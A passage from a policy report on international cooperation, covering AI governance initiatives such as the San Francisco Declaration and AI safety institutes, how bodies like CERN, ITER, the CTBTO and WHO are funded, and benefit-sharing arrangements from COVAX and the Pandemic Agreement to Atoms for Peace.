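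The San Francisco Declaration grew out of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals that had 24 signatories by August. Only ten countries signed the declaration in November. Its purpose is to prevent unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology, according to *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026). A photograph caption in the article lists the partners as Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

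The ten signatories cannot protect the whole supply chain because they do not include the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, or Taiwan, which manufactures most of those chips. The Netherlands does belong to Pax Silica, and Taiwan has separately endorsed that initiative's principles. The declaration provides for five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), so it is not yet the kind of club Nordhaus had in mind. China already treats it as one. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the official Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called it "an exclusive small circle". Restricting who can obtain the technology may reduce misuse, but it does little about the risk that a system fails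 while trusted users are operating it.

The network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that test AI, began in November 2024 with Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The American member has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, so at least one institute can see systems that other governments never see. China was not among the founders. Members can test Chinese models that anyone may download, but they have no comparable access to unreleased ones. In July a Chinese research academy launched its own international initiative on model evaluation. If the two efforts develop separately, governments could get incompatible test results when they need an agreed measurement.

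The Biden administration held one official AI dialogue with China. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), former White House official Ryan Hass called it "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different ideas of its purpose. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping later agreed in Beijing to resume official talks, and the incident channel followed in September.

Hass and his colleague R. David Edelman have spent seven years in unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts. They argue that the two governments can cooperate without trusting each other because they share some fears, including terrorists using AI to make biological weapons and a crisis escalating by accident. The unofficial talks let participants try out ideas that their governments can later disown. According to Hass, meetings that seemed to achieve nothing were followed by sudden advances.

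A channel between two countries leaves out every other country an incident might affect. Australia, for instance, would have no right to be notified through it if its systems were breached again. The channel also leaves out the companies that build the models, which may know about incidents that the two governments don't.

**The Manchester Compact.** Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to win agreement on human control of AI. The G20 is an attractive place to start because it is small and includes both the United States and China. Most countries are not members in their own right, although the African Union and the European Union are, so the compact would need a way for others to join. Members may also boycott meetings, as the United States did with the 2025 summit.

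Edelman points out that AI is largely a private invention and that no state has a monopoly on it. A new commission of about 44 people under the UN's telecommunications agency includes both heads of state and company executives. The executives bring knowledge that diplomats lack, but a body that sets limits on AI would be unwise to let the companies vote on those limits.

### Do rivals have to be inside from the start?

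Guterres told the Shanghai conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", as Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported. The case for including everyone is partly about fairness and partly strategic. A rival that helps to write the rules finds it harder to call them a plot later. If it stays outside, it can use the members' restraint to get ahead of them. China has made the fairness argument at the UN, warning against "a game of the club of wealthy nations", but it is also building an organisation that its main competitor does not belong to.

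The opposing argument is that waiting for a rival to join gives it a veto. The Trump administration's 2025 action plan criticized international bodies for promoting "burdensome regulations" and being open to growing Chinese influence. It favored spreading American technology and letting common standards follow. The point about vetoes does not depend on that view of the UN. The treaty banning all nuclear tests, adopted in 1996, cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it. It is still not in force, largely because several nuclear powers, including the United States and China, have never ratified it.

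The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 without China or France, which already had nuclear weapons and did not join until 1992. The treaty was still useful before then because its main purpose was to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, and most of those countries had joined. A treaty to stop the existing nuclear powers from building more weapons would have been much less useful without China and France.

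By the same reasoning, different AI tasks need different members. Safety research and safeguards for downloadable models can begin in a club that admits others later. Limits on frontier training need both leaders, the United States and China, from the beginning, because if only one accepts them, it may give up its lead.

Theories differ on whether two such countries can make a deal. In Barrett's model, two countries can always sustain full cooperation, but even three may be too many. However, the model assumes that each country cares only about its own gains, not about whether the other gains more, and that concern is greatest when only two powers matter. The Brookings experience suggests starting with a narrow danger that frightens both sides equally, such as AI-assisted terrorism, where neither gains much if the other becomes safer.

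A deal between the two would soon have to include others. About a tenth of the computing power in the leading AI supercomputers is in other countries, and a pause by the leaders would give a third developer its best chance to catch up.

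## Paying for it year after year

A country can remain a member of an institution without paying what it owes. In November 2026 Sabrina Dallafior, the new head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, told members that a quarter of the agency's €83 million annual budget was missing, largely because the United States had not paid its full fee. Deutsch (2026) reported in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that the agency would pause operations in December and might have to interrupt the destruction of banned munitions in Syria.

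Managing slow risks requires steady funding, because a monitoring station or a disease laboratory is of little use if it operates only in years when money is plentiful. The stability of that funding depends on who has the power to cut it.

### Six ways to raise the money

An assessed contribution is a membership fee that a state owes under an agreed formula. A replenishment is a fundraising round, repeated every few years, in which governments pledge voluntary contributions to a fund. Most institutions combine several of the methods below.

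| Method | Who controls the money | How fast it can fall | What it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed contributions | Members jointly, when they vote on the budget | Slowly on paper, but within a year if a large payer withholds its fee | Permanent work such as monitoring and inspection |
| Voluntary gifts | Each donor, who often attaches conditions | Within one national budget | Emergencies and trial projects |
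| Replenishments | The fund's board, where donors carry a lot of weight | At the end of a round, or sooner if donors break pledges | Programmes lasting several years, such as vaccination |
| Contributions in kind | The country that supplies the equipment or staff | Slowly, but one late delivery can hold up everyone | Large shared facilities |
| Levies | Whoever the founding treaty or law names | As fast as the activity they tax | Risks from an industry that is easy to identify |
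| Endowments | Trustees | Slowly, with the financial markets | Small costs that never end |

Levies and endowments are the rarest sources of funding. The international funds that compensate victims of tanker spills charge companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea, so the trade that creates the risk pays for it and no parliament has to approve the money each year. But a levy's income rises and falls with the activity it taxes. The Adaptation Fund, which helps poor countries cope with climate change, relied heavily on a 2% share of the carbon credits from certain projects. When the price of those credits collapsed in the early 2010s, the fund had to ask governments for donations.

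An endowment avoids the yearly argument over funding but needs a lot of money at the start. The Crop Trust uses one to help pay for seed collections, which are fairly cheap to keep and very hard to replace. A body that spent $500 million a year would need about $12.5 billion if it drew 4% annually, and few governments would hand over that much for a danger they cannot yet see.

### Fees that follow income

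CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has relied on assessed contributions since European states founded it in 1954. Its 25 members owe 1.232 billion Swiss francs for 2026, according to CERN's *2026 annual contributions*. Fees depend on national income, so Germany owes 20.4% of the total and Estonia less than 0.2%. Nine associate members, which have fewer rights, together owe another 43 million francs. India, an associate, owes 18.9 million, more than Finland, a full member.

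The formula also gives members an agreed way to cover small losses. In 2026 CERN waived the fee of Ukraine, an associate member at war, and divided the shortfall among full members in proportion to their shares. The fee was about a million francs, so Germany's share was roughly 209,000 francs.

Large contributors have extra influence but not outright control. According to CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026), the finance committee needed support from a majority of the members voting, and from members providing at least 51% of all contributions, to recommend that report. Germany, Britain and France together pay 48.5%, just short of the share needed to block a proposal under this rule, but they could block one with almost any fourth member.

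Some of the money also returns to member countries through supply contracts. CERN divides each member's share of these contracts by its share of the budget. A country that pays 10% of the budget and wins 8% of the contracts scores 0.8, and CERN's *Member States’ Industrial Returns and Statuses* classes any member below 1 as "poorly balanced". Firms in those countries then get some help winning later contracts. A finance minister who doubts the value of particle physics can at least see what local companies earn from it.

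It is hard to say how much of CERN's stability comes from the fee formula, because most of its members are rich neighbours and its research gives none of them much of a military lead. A body that inspects its members, or asks them to hold back, will get less goodwill from them even if it charges the same fees.

### Parts instead of cash

In 2006, China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the founding agreement for ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Europe bears about 45% of the construction cost and the others about 9% each. Members contribute roughly nine-tenths of this as components, which they order mainly from their own firms. Contracts for national industry therefore make up most of the payment at ITER, whereas at CERN they are a side benefit of the fee. Governments like ITER's arrangement because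 the money stays at home and their companies learn to build parts for fusion reactors.

The original plan was to switch on the ITER fusion reactor in 2016, at a construction cost of about €5 billion. The estimate had passed €20 billion by 2024, when ITER's managers presented a new schedule and asked for about €5 billion more. Research is now due to start in 2034, and operation with the fuel that produces substantial fusion power is due to start in 2039.

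Some of this happened because nobody had built such a machine before and because the pandemic closed factories, but payment in kind made the problems harder to fix. Several members made sections of the same structures, and the sections had to fit together precisely. When engineers found misshapen edges on some vessel sections and cracks in cooling pipes, the repairs delayed the assembly of parts that had arrived on time. A design change could also raise one member's costs and lower another's, and for years the central team had neither the authority to impose changes nor the cash to pay for them. Members later created a reserve fund to cover such changes.

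ITER is a best-shot good, a single machine that could serve everyone, but its founders in effect made its construction depend on the slowest supplier. One advantage of the arrangement is that members find it hard to take back what they have already delivered. Russia kept sending parts after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, including a large magnet that reached France early the next year. A cash budget might not have held up as well after the invasion.

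### Why states fund a treaty that is not in force

The treaty banning nuclear tests still lacks the ratifications it needs, so the organisation it would create does not yet legally exist. A preparatory commission in Vienna, usually called the CTBTO after that future organisation, has been building the monitoring system since 1997. At the end of 2025 the commission had 325 staff and 293 certified stations out of a planned 321, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The stations detect vibrations in the ground, sound waves in the sea and air, and radioactive particles. The budget for 2026 is $139.3 million.

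States pay for the monitoring network partly because they benefit from it immediately. All 187 signatories can use the data, including countries that could never afford their own network, and the stations detected all of North Korea's announced nuclear tests. The same instruments register earthquakes, and in 2025 the commission signed agreements with Cuba and Peru to support tsunami warnings. States that have not signed the treaty, such as India, have no right to the data, which makes free riding less attractive than it would be with a true public good.

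The data also matters more when governments distrust one another. Lederer (2026) reported in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that in late 2025 the United States and Russia threatened to resume nuclear testing, and Donald Trump accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny. A shared record lets every other government judge such claims without relying on the accuser's intelligence services.

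Even governments that dislike the treaty have wanted its monitoring network. George W. Bush's administration opposed the treaty and fell behind on the fees until the United States, owing $38 million, lost its vote in 2007 (The Washington Times, 2007). Ten years later Trump's first administration asked Congress for the full American fee of $31 million, citing the monitoring network as the reason (Arms Control Association, *CTBTO Funding Included in State FY 2018 Budget Request*). Congress then restricted funding for the commission in a defence act but made an exception for the network. In June 2026 Foster proposed repealing the restriction (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*).

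This support has weakened. By the end of 2025 the commission had collected 84.3% of the dollar part of that year's fees, down from 95.4% a year earlier. CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2025) lists 104 states as having paid in full and 20, including the United States, as having paid in part. On 23 August 2026, CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026) did not list the United States among the states that had paid any of that year's fees. China and Russia had each paid part of theirs.

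Members have also frozen the budget at its 2025 level, so inflation reduces what it buys. Much of the equipment is near or past the end of its useful life, and in May 2026 the European Union warned that the freeze was adding to a backlog of maintenance. In the *EU Statement on the occasion of the sixty-ninth session* (EEAS, 2026), the EU also invited the commission's staff to share contingency plans in case fees remained unpaid. Members could have taken back a $26.1 million surplus from 2022 and 2023, but they left $12.4 million of it with the commission, mostly to maintain stations. Because the stations will need parts every year, this one-time money provides only temporary relief.

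### WHO and the price of earmarked money

WHO charges fees too, but it reports that they covered only 16% of its approved budget in 2020–21. Governments and foundations gave most of the rest voluntarily, and they usually limited what WHO could spend it on.

Earmarking can leave an organisation short of money while it has funds in the bank, because a grant for polio, for example, cannot be used to pay an influenza specialist. In a paper for its members' assembly in May 2025, WHO put the gap between its approved budget and the money available at $210 million. The deficit in its operations was $581 million, including $317 million for the salaries of existing staff. The figures differed mainly because donors had tied most of the available money to particular uses.

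Trump gave notice in January 2025 that the United States would leave WHO, and it left a year later. The country had supplied about 18% of WHO's funding, and it also refused to pay its fees for 2024 and 2025. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told member states that this refusal and aid cuts elsewhere would leave WHO $560 million to $650 million short for salaries in 2026–27, according to Gulf Times' *US funding cuts created major budget gap*. The table combines figures from the WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Programme Budget 2026–2027* (2025) and Modern Diplomacy's *WHO to Cut Over 2,000 Jobs by Mid-2026 Amid Funding Gap* (2025).

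| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base budget for 2026–27 | $5.3 billion (first proposal) | $4.2 billion | −21% |
| Base budget for the African region | $1.326 billion | $1.139 billion | −14% |
| Staff | 9,401 (January 2025) | 7,030 (projected for June 2026) | −25% |

The first row slightly overstates the loss because WHO never had the $5.3 billion. Its base budget for 2024–25 was about $5 billion, so the real fall was nearer 15%. But members had not fully funded even the smaller budget. The shortfall was $1.06 billion in November 2025, down from $1.7 billion in May, according to The New Arab's *WHO to shed over 2,000 jobs by mid-2026, document shows*. WHO hoped for another $1.1 billion, some of it from deals still under negotiation.

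Other countries replaced only a little of what the United States had given. Germany pledged an extra €10 million, according to Pandora Report (2025), while cutting its overall aid budget. That was about 1% of the gap remaining in November. Members also agreed to raise their fees by 20%, but if fees cover 16% of a budget, this adds only about 3% to the total.

The cuts also affected emergency work. At the assembly in May 2026, delegates warned that staff losses were reducing WHO's ability to respond to crises, as Health Policy Watch's *Operational risks amidst WHO cuts* reported. The Bundibugyo outbreak severely tested the smaller organisation, although nobody can say how many cases a larger one would have prevented.

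### The Pandemic Fund

The Pandemic Fund, which donors set up at the World Bank in 2022, pays for laboratories, disease surveillance and trained staff in poorer countries. Rich countries get earlier warning of outbreaks, and poorer countries get some of the help that Welsh pointed out was missing from the International Health Regulations.

The Pandemic Fund is small relative to the need. WHO and the World Bank had estimated that preparedness needed about $10.5 billion a year in extra international money, but the fund began with less than $2 billion. In 2024 it sought at least $2 billion more, and by the end of October donors had pledged $982 million. Up to $667 million of this was pledged by Joe Biden's administration, which needed Congress to supply the money and left office within three months.

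The fund has awarded about $1.4 billion since 2023, including the grants of February 2026, which is 13% of one year's estimated need. The money is spent later than it is awarded, because the fund sends its grants through bodies such as the World Bank and UNICEF, which pay for national projects as the work proceeds, usually over about three years.

### What happens when the largest payer leaves

Suppose 25 countries share a $500 million yearly budget according to CERN's 2026 scale, and Germany, the largest payer, leaves. The others can keep the budget at $500 million and divide Germany's bill in proportion to their own shares, or they can keep their bills the same and accept a smaller budget. If the country that leaves paid a share s, the two results are:

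- every remaining bill rises by s/(1 − s), or
- the budget falls by s.

With s at 20.4%, bills rise by 25.7% or the budget falls by 20.4%, to $397.8 million.

| Member | Bill before ($ million) | Bill if the others hold the budget | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 102.2 | 0 | n/a |
| Britain | 75.4 | 94.7 | 19.4 |
| France | 64.8 | 81.5 | 16.7 |
| Italy | 48.2 | 60.6 | 12.4 |
| Spain | 35.1 | 44.1 | 9.0 |
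| Netherlands | 25.3 | 31.8 | 6.5 |
| Switzerland | 18.9 | 23.7 | 4.8 |
| The other 18 together | 130.2 | 163.6 | 33.4 |

Holding the budget steady is risky because the higher bills may lead another country to leave. If Britain also left, everyone else would owe 55% more than at the start. Letting the budget fall is risky too, because some spending is hard to cut. If 60% of the money goes on things like maintaining stations, the whole 20.4% has to come out of the other 40%, which shrinks by about half. Members could also cover part of the gap. If the remaining 24 accepted a 10% rise, the budget would fall by 12.5%, to about $438 million.

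The danger grows quickly with the size of the largest share. Schaefer (2026) told Congress that the United States owes 22% of the UN's regular budget, which is the most UN members have agreed any country should owe. If the United States left, the other members' bills would rise by 28% to replace its share. In a club of the G7 countries that charged strictly by income, the American share would be nearly 60%, and the others would have to pay about two and a half times as much to replace it. A cap on the largest fee means smaller members pay more every year, but it limits how much their bills would rise if the largest member left.

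### Early signs of trouble

Late payment is the easiest warning sign to track, as long as the same dates are compared across years, since many governments pay late every year. It is much more serious when the largest payer stops than when a few states owe small debts, which mean little. The United Nations (2023) recorded that some states had owed money for conferences on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1995, and the treaty survived.

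Arrears can also shrink. In January 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, warned of "imminent financial collapse", according to Devex's *US funding pledge insufficient to avert UN financial woes*. The Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* describes how the General Assembly changed its financial rules in June to ease the cash shortage. In September the United States paid $725 million towards its debt, according to Reuters' *US pays $725 million to UN, easing its debt dispute* (2026). That helped, but by the time late money arrives, an organisation has usually frozen hiring and postponed repairs.

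A large payer's budget plans can show funding trouble earlier than its arrears do. The Trump administration's request for 2027 would cut American fees to international organisations by 79% and support only seven bodies, according to USGLC's *Proposed cuts to diplomacy and international assistance out of step*. Congress may refuse, as it did with some of the UN cuts that the White House wanted for 2026. The United States is the largest payer to the UN, the chemical weapons body and the test-ban commission, and used to be the largest payer to WHO, so one decision in Washington can leave many institutions short of money at the same time.

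For bodies that rely on donations, the share of money given without conditions is more revealing than the total, as WHO's salary gap showed. For those that raise money in replenishment rounds, the gap between the target and the pledges is also informative. In 2025 Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries, received pledges of a little over $9 billion against a target of $11.9 billion. The Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, received pledges of about $11.3 billion against a target of $18 billion. Fundraisers may set targets high on purpose, so a gap that grows over several rounds, or a growing gap between pledges and payments, is better evidence of a funding problem than a single shortfall.

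### Promises of money for AI

Governments have promised little money for shared work on AI so far, and most of it is for access to the technology. The largest proposal is Guterres's plan for a global fund to help developing countries with AI skills, data and computing power. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he said the target was $3 billion. Contributions would be voluntary, so no country would be obliged to pay any of it.

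Current AI, a foundation that began at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, has firmer backing. It supports AI in the public interest, such as open datasets and tools. France, several other governments, companies and charities launched it with $400 million in pledges, and it aims to reach $2.5 billion over five years. Even if every backer pays in full, $400 million is far less than CERN's members owe in a single year.

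Money for shared safety research is scarcer. The Alignment Project, which Britain's AI Security Institute leads with Canadian and other partners, funds research on keeping AI systems under control. It started with about £15 million in 2025 and had about £27 million by February 2026, partly from AI companies. The UN's scientific panel on AI also depends on voluntary donors, and it could lapse without a vote if they stopped giving.

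Some governments offer help in kind. China, for example, is offering 5,000 training places and will decide what the courses teach. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) recommends coalitions that pool computing resources and expertise, and mentions a Brazilian plan to support 100 joint research projects with partners in Latin America and Africa. Computing power should be easier to share than parts of a reactor, because a delay to one country's data centre does not stop the others from working. However, Russia could not easily take back its magnet, whereas the owner of a data centre can cut off access overnight.

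Voluntary contributions may be enough for training courses and research grants, which can shrink in a bad year and still be useful. They suit an AI incident centre or an inspectorate poorly, because a donor that disliked one finding could stop paying for the next. Assessed fees would make that harder, but the chemical weapons inspectors have assessed fees and were still missing a quarter of their budget at the start of December 2026.

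## Sharing access fairly without spreading the danger

Governments contribute more than money to joint institutions. A country may hand over samples of a dangerous virus and expect vaccines in return, or promise never to build a nuclear weapon and expect technology. Benefit sharing means rules that give countries a share of the products or gains from something they helped make possible or agreed to restrict.

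Sharing access fairly is difficult largely because of timing. Laboratories need a virus sample in the first days of an outbreak, but a vaccine takes months to develop. By then its maker no longer needs the country that supplied the sample, and every government wants the first doses. Sharing can also create danger when a country receives the technology it was promised and uses it to build a weapon.

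### COVAX and the queue for vaccines

COVAX, short for COVID-19 Vaccines Global Access, was set up in June 2020 to buy vaccines for the whole world. Gavi, WHO and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, ran it, and UNICEF handled deliveries. *The Race for COVID-19 Vaccines* describes a plan for rich and poor countries to buy through COVAX, which would back several experimental vaccines at once in case some failed and use its size to bargain for low prices. Richer countries would pay for their own doses, while donors would pay for 92 poorer economies to vaccinate up to 20% of their people. The target was 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, about half of them for developing countries.

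Rich governments preferred to buy this insurance separately. *More Pain, More Gain!* counts at least 45 advance purchase agreements among eight buyers, including nine each for the United States and Britain, eight for Canada and seven for the European Union. Each government had a good reason to over-order. Suppose five experimental vaccines each have an even chance of working. A country that orders enough of each for its whole population has a 97% chance that at least one works, but on average it gets two and a half times what it needs. A shared pool could have sent the surplus to other members.

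COVAX's own orders were less secure. According to *International Collaboration to Ensure Equitable Access to Vaccines for COVID‐19*, COVAX had agreements for 370 million vaccine doses from AstraZeneca or Novavax. Another 500 million depended on a memorandum of understanding with Johnson & Johnson, and 200 million on a "statement of intent" with Sanofi and GSK, whose vaccine did not receive European approval until late 2022. For the rest, COVAX relied mainly on options and rights of first refusal. Its main early supplier was the Serum Institute of India, and India halted most vaccine exports from March 2021 until late that year to deal with its own epidemic.

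| Date | Doses COVAX planned to deliver | Doses it had delivered |
|---|---|---|
| End of March 2021 | Up to 100 million | 38 million |
| End of 2021 | 2 billion | 957 million |
| End of 2023, when it closed | n/a | Nearly 2 billion |

*COVAX and COVID‐19 Vaccine Inequity* reports that people worldwide had received 9.72 billion doses by December 2021, only 73 million of them in low-income countries. Those countries have roughly 8% of the world's people but received less than 1% of the doses. Contracts reserved about a fifth of COVAX's doses for high-income countries. In late January 2022, only 9.7% of people in low-income countries had received at least one dose, according to *COVAX and equitable access to COVID-19 vaccines*.

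*COVAX and COVID‐19 Vaccine Inequity* blames the inequity mostly on rich countries' separate deals with manufacturers. *Political Prioritization of Access to Medicines and Right to Health* calls a similar argument "highly stretched" and points to manufacturers that served rich customers first, under contracts that outsiders could not inspect. These explanations largely overlap, since the separate deals created the orders that manufacturers filled first. *Shared health governance, mutual collective accountability, and transparency in COVAX* adds that patents limited supply and that COVAX took no firm position on waiving them. A waiver might have helped eventually, but new factories would probably have come too late for the worst shortages of early 2021.

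COVAX still saved many lives. When it closed, Gavi credited it with preventing about 2.7 million deaths in lower-income countries. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated in 2022 that vaccines from all sources had prevented 19.8 million deaths worldwide in their first year, 7.4 million of them in countries eligible for COVAX's subsidised doses. Many of those countries also bought or made vaccines themselves, so COVAX accounts for only part of the 7.4 million. The same team calculated that vaccination would have prevented 45% more deaths in low-income countries if each had reached 20% coverage by the end of 2021. These figures depend on models of what would have happened without vaccines, but they suggest that many people died because of the delay.

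By the time COVAX had delivered nearly 2 billion doses, vaccines were plentiful. In December 2021 alone, poorer countries turned down more than 100 million donated doses, mostly because the doses were about to expire. An access rule should therefore be judged by whether countries receive their promised share while supply is short, because a programme's final total can hide a failure to deliver it then.

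### Influenza contracts signed in advance

WHO's members already had one answer to this problem, but only for influenza. In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of a dangerous bird flu virus after learning that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine. Indonesia had supplied the virus for free and might not have been able to afford the vaccine. After four years of negotiation, members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011.

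Under the framework, countries send influenza viruses with pandemic potential to a WHO-coordinated network of laboratories. A vaccine maker that wants these viruses first signs a contract with WHO and chooses at least two commitments from a list. It can, for example, donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine as it is produced, reserve at least another 10% at affordable prices, or license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries. Companies that use the network also pay a combined $28 million a year, about half the network's running costs in 2010.

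Getting a share of doses as they are made is worth much more than getting the same number at an unspecified date. COVAX mostly had to wait its turn. If a factory makes 10 million doses in its first week, a 10% share gives WHO a million that week, however many other customers are waiting.

There has been no influenza pandemic since 2011, so nobody knows how well the contracts would work. A contract with a company also does not stop a government from banning exports, as India did in 2021. The framework's access rules cover physical samples, not genetic sequences. Chinese scientists published the sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and the American company Moderna used it to design a vaccine within days, without needing a sample.

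### A fifth of production, if companies sign

The Pandemic Agreement extends the influenza approach to other pathogens and also covers genetic sequences. Under the text that WHO members adopted in 2025, each participating manufacturer would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of its vaccines, treatments and tests during a pandemic emergency, as it produces them. Manufacturers would donate at least 10% of their production, and WHO could buy the rest of the 20% at affordable prices. WHO would distribute the products according to risk and need.

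If this rule had covered every vaccine dose given in 2021, WHO would have received 20% of them, or about 1.9 billion, twice what COVAX delivered. But the rule binds only companies that sign a contract. If those companies make 60% of the world's supply, WHO's share falls to 12% of the total.

An annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement has to settle how countries share pathogens and which companies must sign. Talks on it began in July 2025, and in May 2026 members extended them to May 2027. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, by Linde Buder of the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, explains the two rival designs from the July session. Both would use laboratories that WHO coordinates, recognised databases and binding contracts, but they differ over who holds the data and when a company's obligations begin.

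| | Africa Group's federated model | European Union's hybrid model |
|---|---|---|
| Where genetic data stay | In databases that the supplying countries choose, ideally national ones | In databases that WHO recognises, including some that do not identify users |
| How researchers use data | They register once and run analyses where the data are held, with downloads only if the supplier permits | They use the databases under standard terms |
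| When a manufacturer signs a benefit-sharing contract | Before access | Before access, later, or not at all, as the supplying country chooses |

African countries want a system that no company can bypass. Algeria, speaking for the Africa Group and three other countries in November, said that "access by design and benefit by convenience" would not earn suppliers' trust (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). Caribbean states recalled being among the last to receive COVID-19 vaccines, even though others had shared samples and sequences promptly.

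The EU's proposal builds on the fact that scientists already share sequences on many platforms. Its slides, *PABS Hybrid Model* (2026), stress that no country would have to share openly and that a supplier could insist on a contract first. Critics worry that the African design would slow research. In response, the African proposal cites a European genomics project that runs a similar system across 22 countries and answers queries in about 5 to 30 minutes, according to Cullinan's *Pandemic Talks* (2026). Those times are reassuring for simple queries, but scientists tracking a new virus may need to compare thousands of sequences repeatedly with tools the local database does not have.

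Shashikant and Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Working group considers conceptual design of PABS system*, criticise the EU model from the standpoint of the advocacy group Third World Network. One of the model's options lets a company receive samples after promising to sign a contract later, and they point out that the proposal sets no deadline for signing and no penalty for breaking the promise. This is a serious flaw, because the company would already have the samples and little reason to sign promptly. They also object that WHO could not easily collect benefits from users it cannot identify.

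Both models face a problem that drafting may not solve. Once a virus has spread to many countries, a company can get it from whichever one asks for the least in return. The bargaining power that comes from samples is therefore close to a weakest-link good, in that strict contracts in nine countries secure little if a tenth country gives the same virus away.

### Contracts before obligations

More than 80 developing countries, with about 75% of the world's population, want the annex to be based on standard contracts, and they presented drafts in December 2025. They want companies' obligations settled before they accept a duty to share samples. In September, a delegate told Ramakrishnan that developing countries could not take on that duty while rich countries refused access contracts and early benefits.

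Early benefits matter because the 20% target applies only in a pandemic emergency. For smaller international emergencies, the agreement leaves "options" for access to products to be set out in the annex. A country fighting a regional Ebola epidemic could supply the virus but have no claim to a fixed share of the vaccine. Some rich countries want access to pathogens that cause such emergencies without promising products at that stage.

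The South Centre's *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* (2026) proposes that countries' duties should begin only after a minimum number of manufacturers have joined. This resembles the rule that worked best in Barrett and Dannenberg's trade experiment, where a penalty took effect only once enough players had committed to contribute. The proposed minimum would protect suppliers from sharing samples and getting nothing in return, but manufacturers could delay the whole system by staying out.

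Knowledge Ecology International, a campaign group that works on access to medicines, proposes in *IGWG 7* (2026) that countries let a manufacturer register or sell a pandemic product only if it has an access agreement with WHO, whether or not it used shared samples. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, argues that governments have more reliable power over sales than over the origin of a sequence. That is probably right in ordinary times, but in an emergency a minister would have to keep an effective vaccine from the country's own citizens to punish a company that had not signed. The threat to block sales is more believable if companies must sign years before an emergency.

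The United States has pressed African governments to trade pathogen information for health aid in bilateral deals, according to Health Policy Watch's *African Countries Affirm Support for Multilateral Pandemic Agreement*. A government that urgently needs clinics may reasonably accept, but every such deal gives companies another possible source of samples outside the shared system. COVAX had the same problem when vaccine buyers made separate deals.

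After the November session, Tovar da Silva Nunes, the Brazilian co-chair of the talks, reported considerable progress on access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). The length of the talks is a burden for poorer countries. Lia Tadesse Gebremedhin, a former Ethiopian health minister, said on the podcast *Global Health Matters* that some countries sent 20 to 25 experts to the earlier treaty negotiations, while African countries might have only one or two, as Health Policy Watch reported.

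### Atoms for Peace

Nuclear technology is riskier to share than vaccines, which are hard to turn into weapons. In December 1953 US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, an international programme to spread the civilian uses of nuclear science. The United States and other suppliers then provided research reactors and trained scientists from dozens of countries.

Canada gave India a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water for it, on the understanding that India would use both peacefully. India used plutonium from the reactor in the nuclear device it exploded in 1974, and called the explosion peaceful. The suppliers had no agreed way to take the technology back.

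By then the Non-Proliferation Treaty had turned the sharing of nuclear technology into a formal bargain. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, the treaty recognised their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and committed members to share equipment, materials and knowledge. The nuclear powers also promised to negotiate on disarmament. Help with reactors or medical isotopes is one of the few immediate rewards for a country that has renounced nuclear weapons. But the plants that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs.

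The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann tested how dangerous this help was in *Spreading Temptation* (2009), using more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received civilian help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to acquire bombs, especially if they faced a security threat. He argued that the training and materials made a bomb look cheaper and gave leaders more confidence that they could build one.

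Critics doubted that ordinary civilian help was the main cause. Matthew Kroenig separately found that what mattered most was "sensitive" assistance, such as bomb designs, large amounts of weapons-grade material, or plants to enrich uranium or extract plutonium. A government that already wants a bomb may also sign civilian agreements as cover, in which case the agreements are partly a result of that aim. Because only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons, a few cases can strongly affect the statistics.

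Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. Power programmes make a country more able to build weapons, but they also attract scrutiny and leave it with more to lose from sanctions. But Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found in 2014 that technical aid from the IAEA was associated with weapons programmes when it concerned the nuclear fuel cycle. These findings are fairly consistent if the danger depends on the kind of help. A power reactor that relies on foreign fuel gives outsiders some leverage over its owner, while an enrichment plant reduces that leverage.

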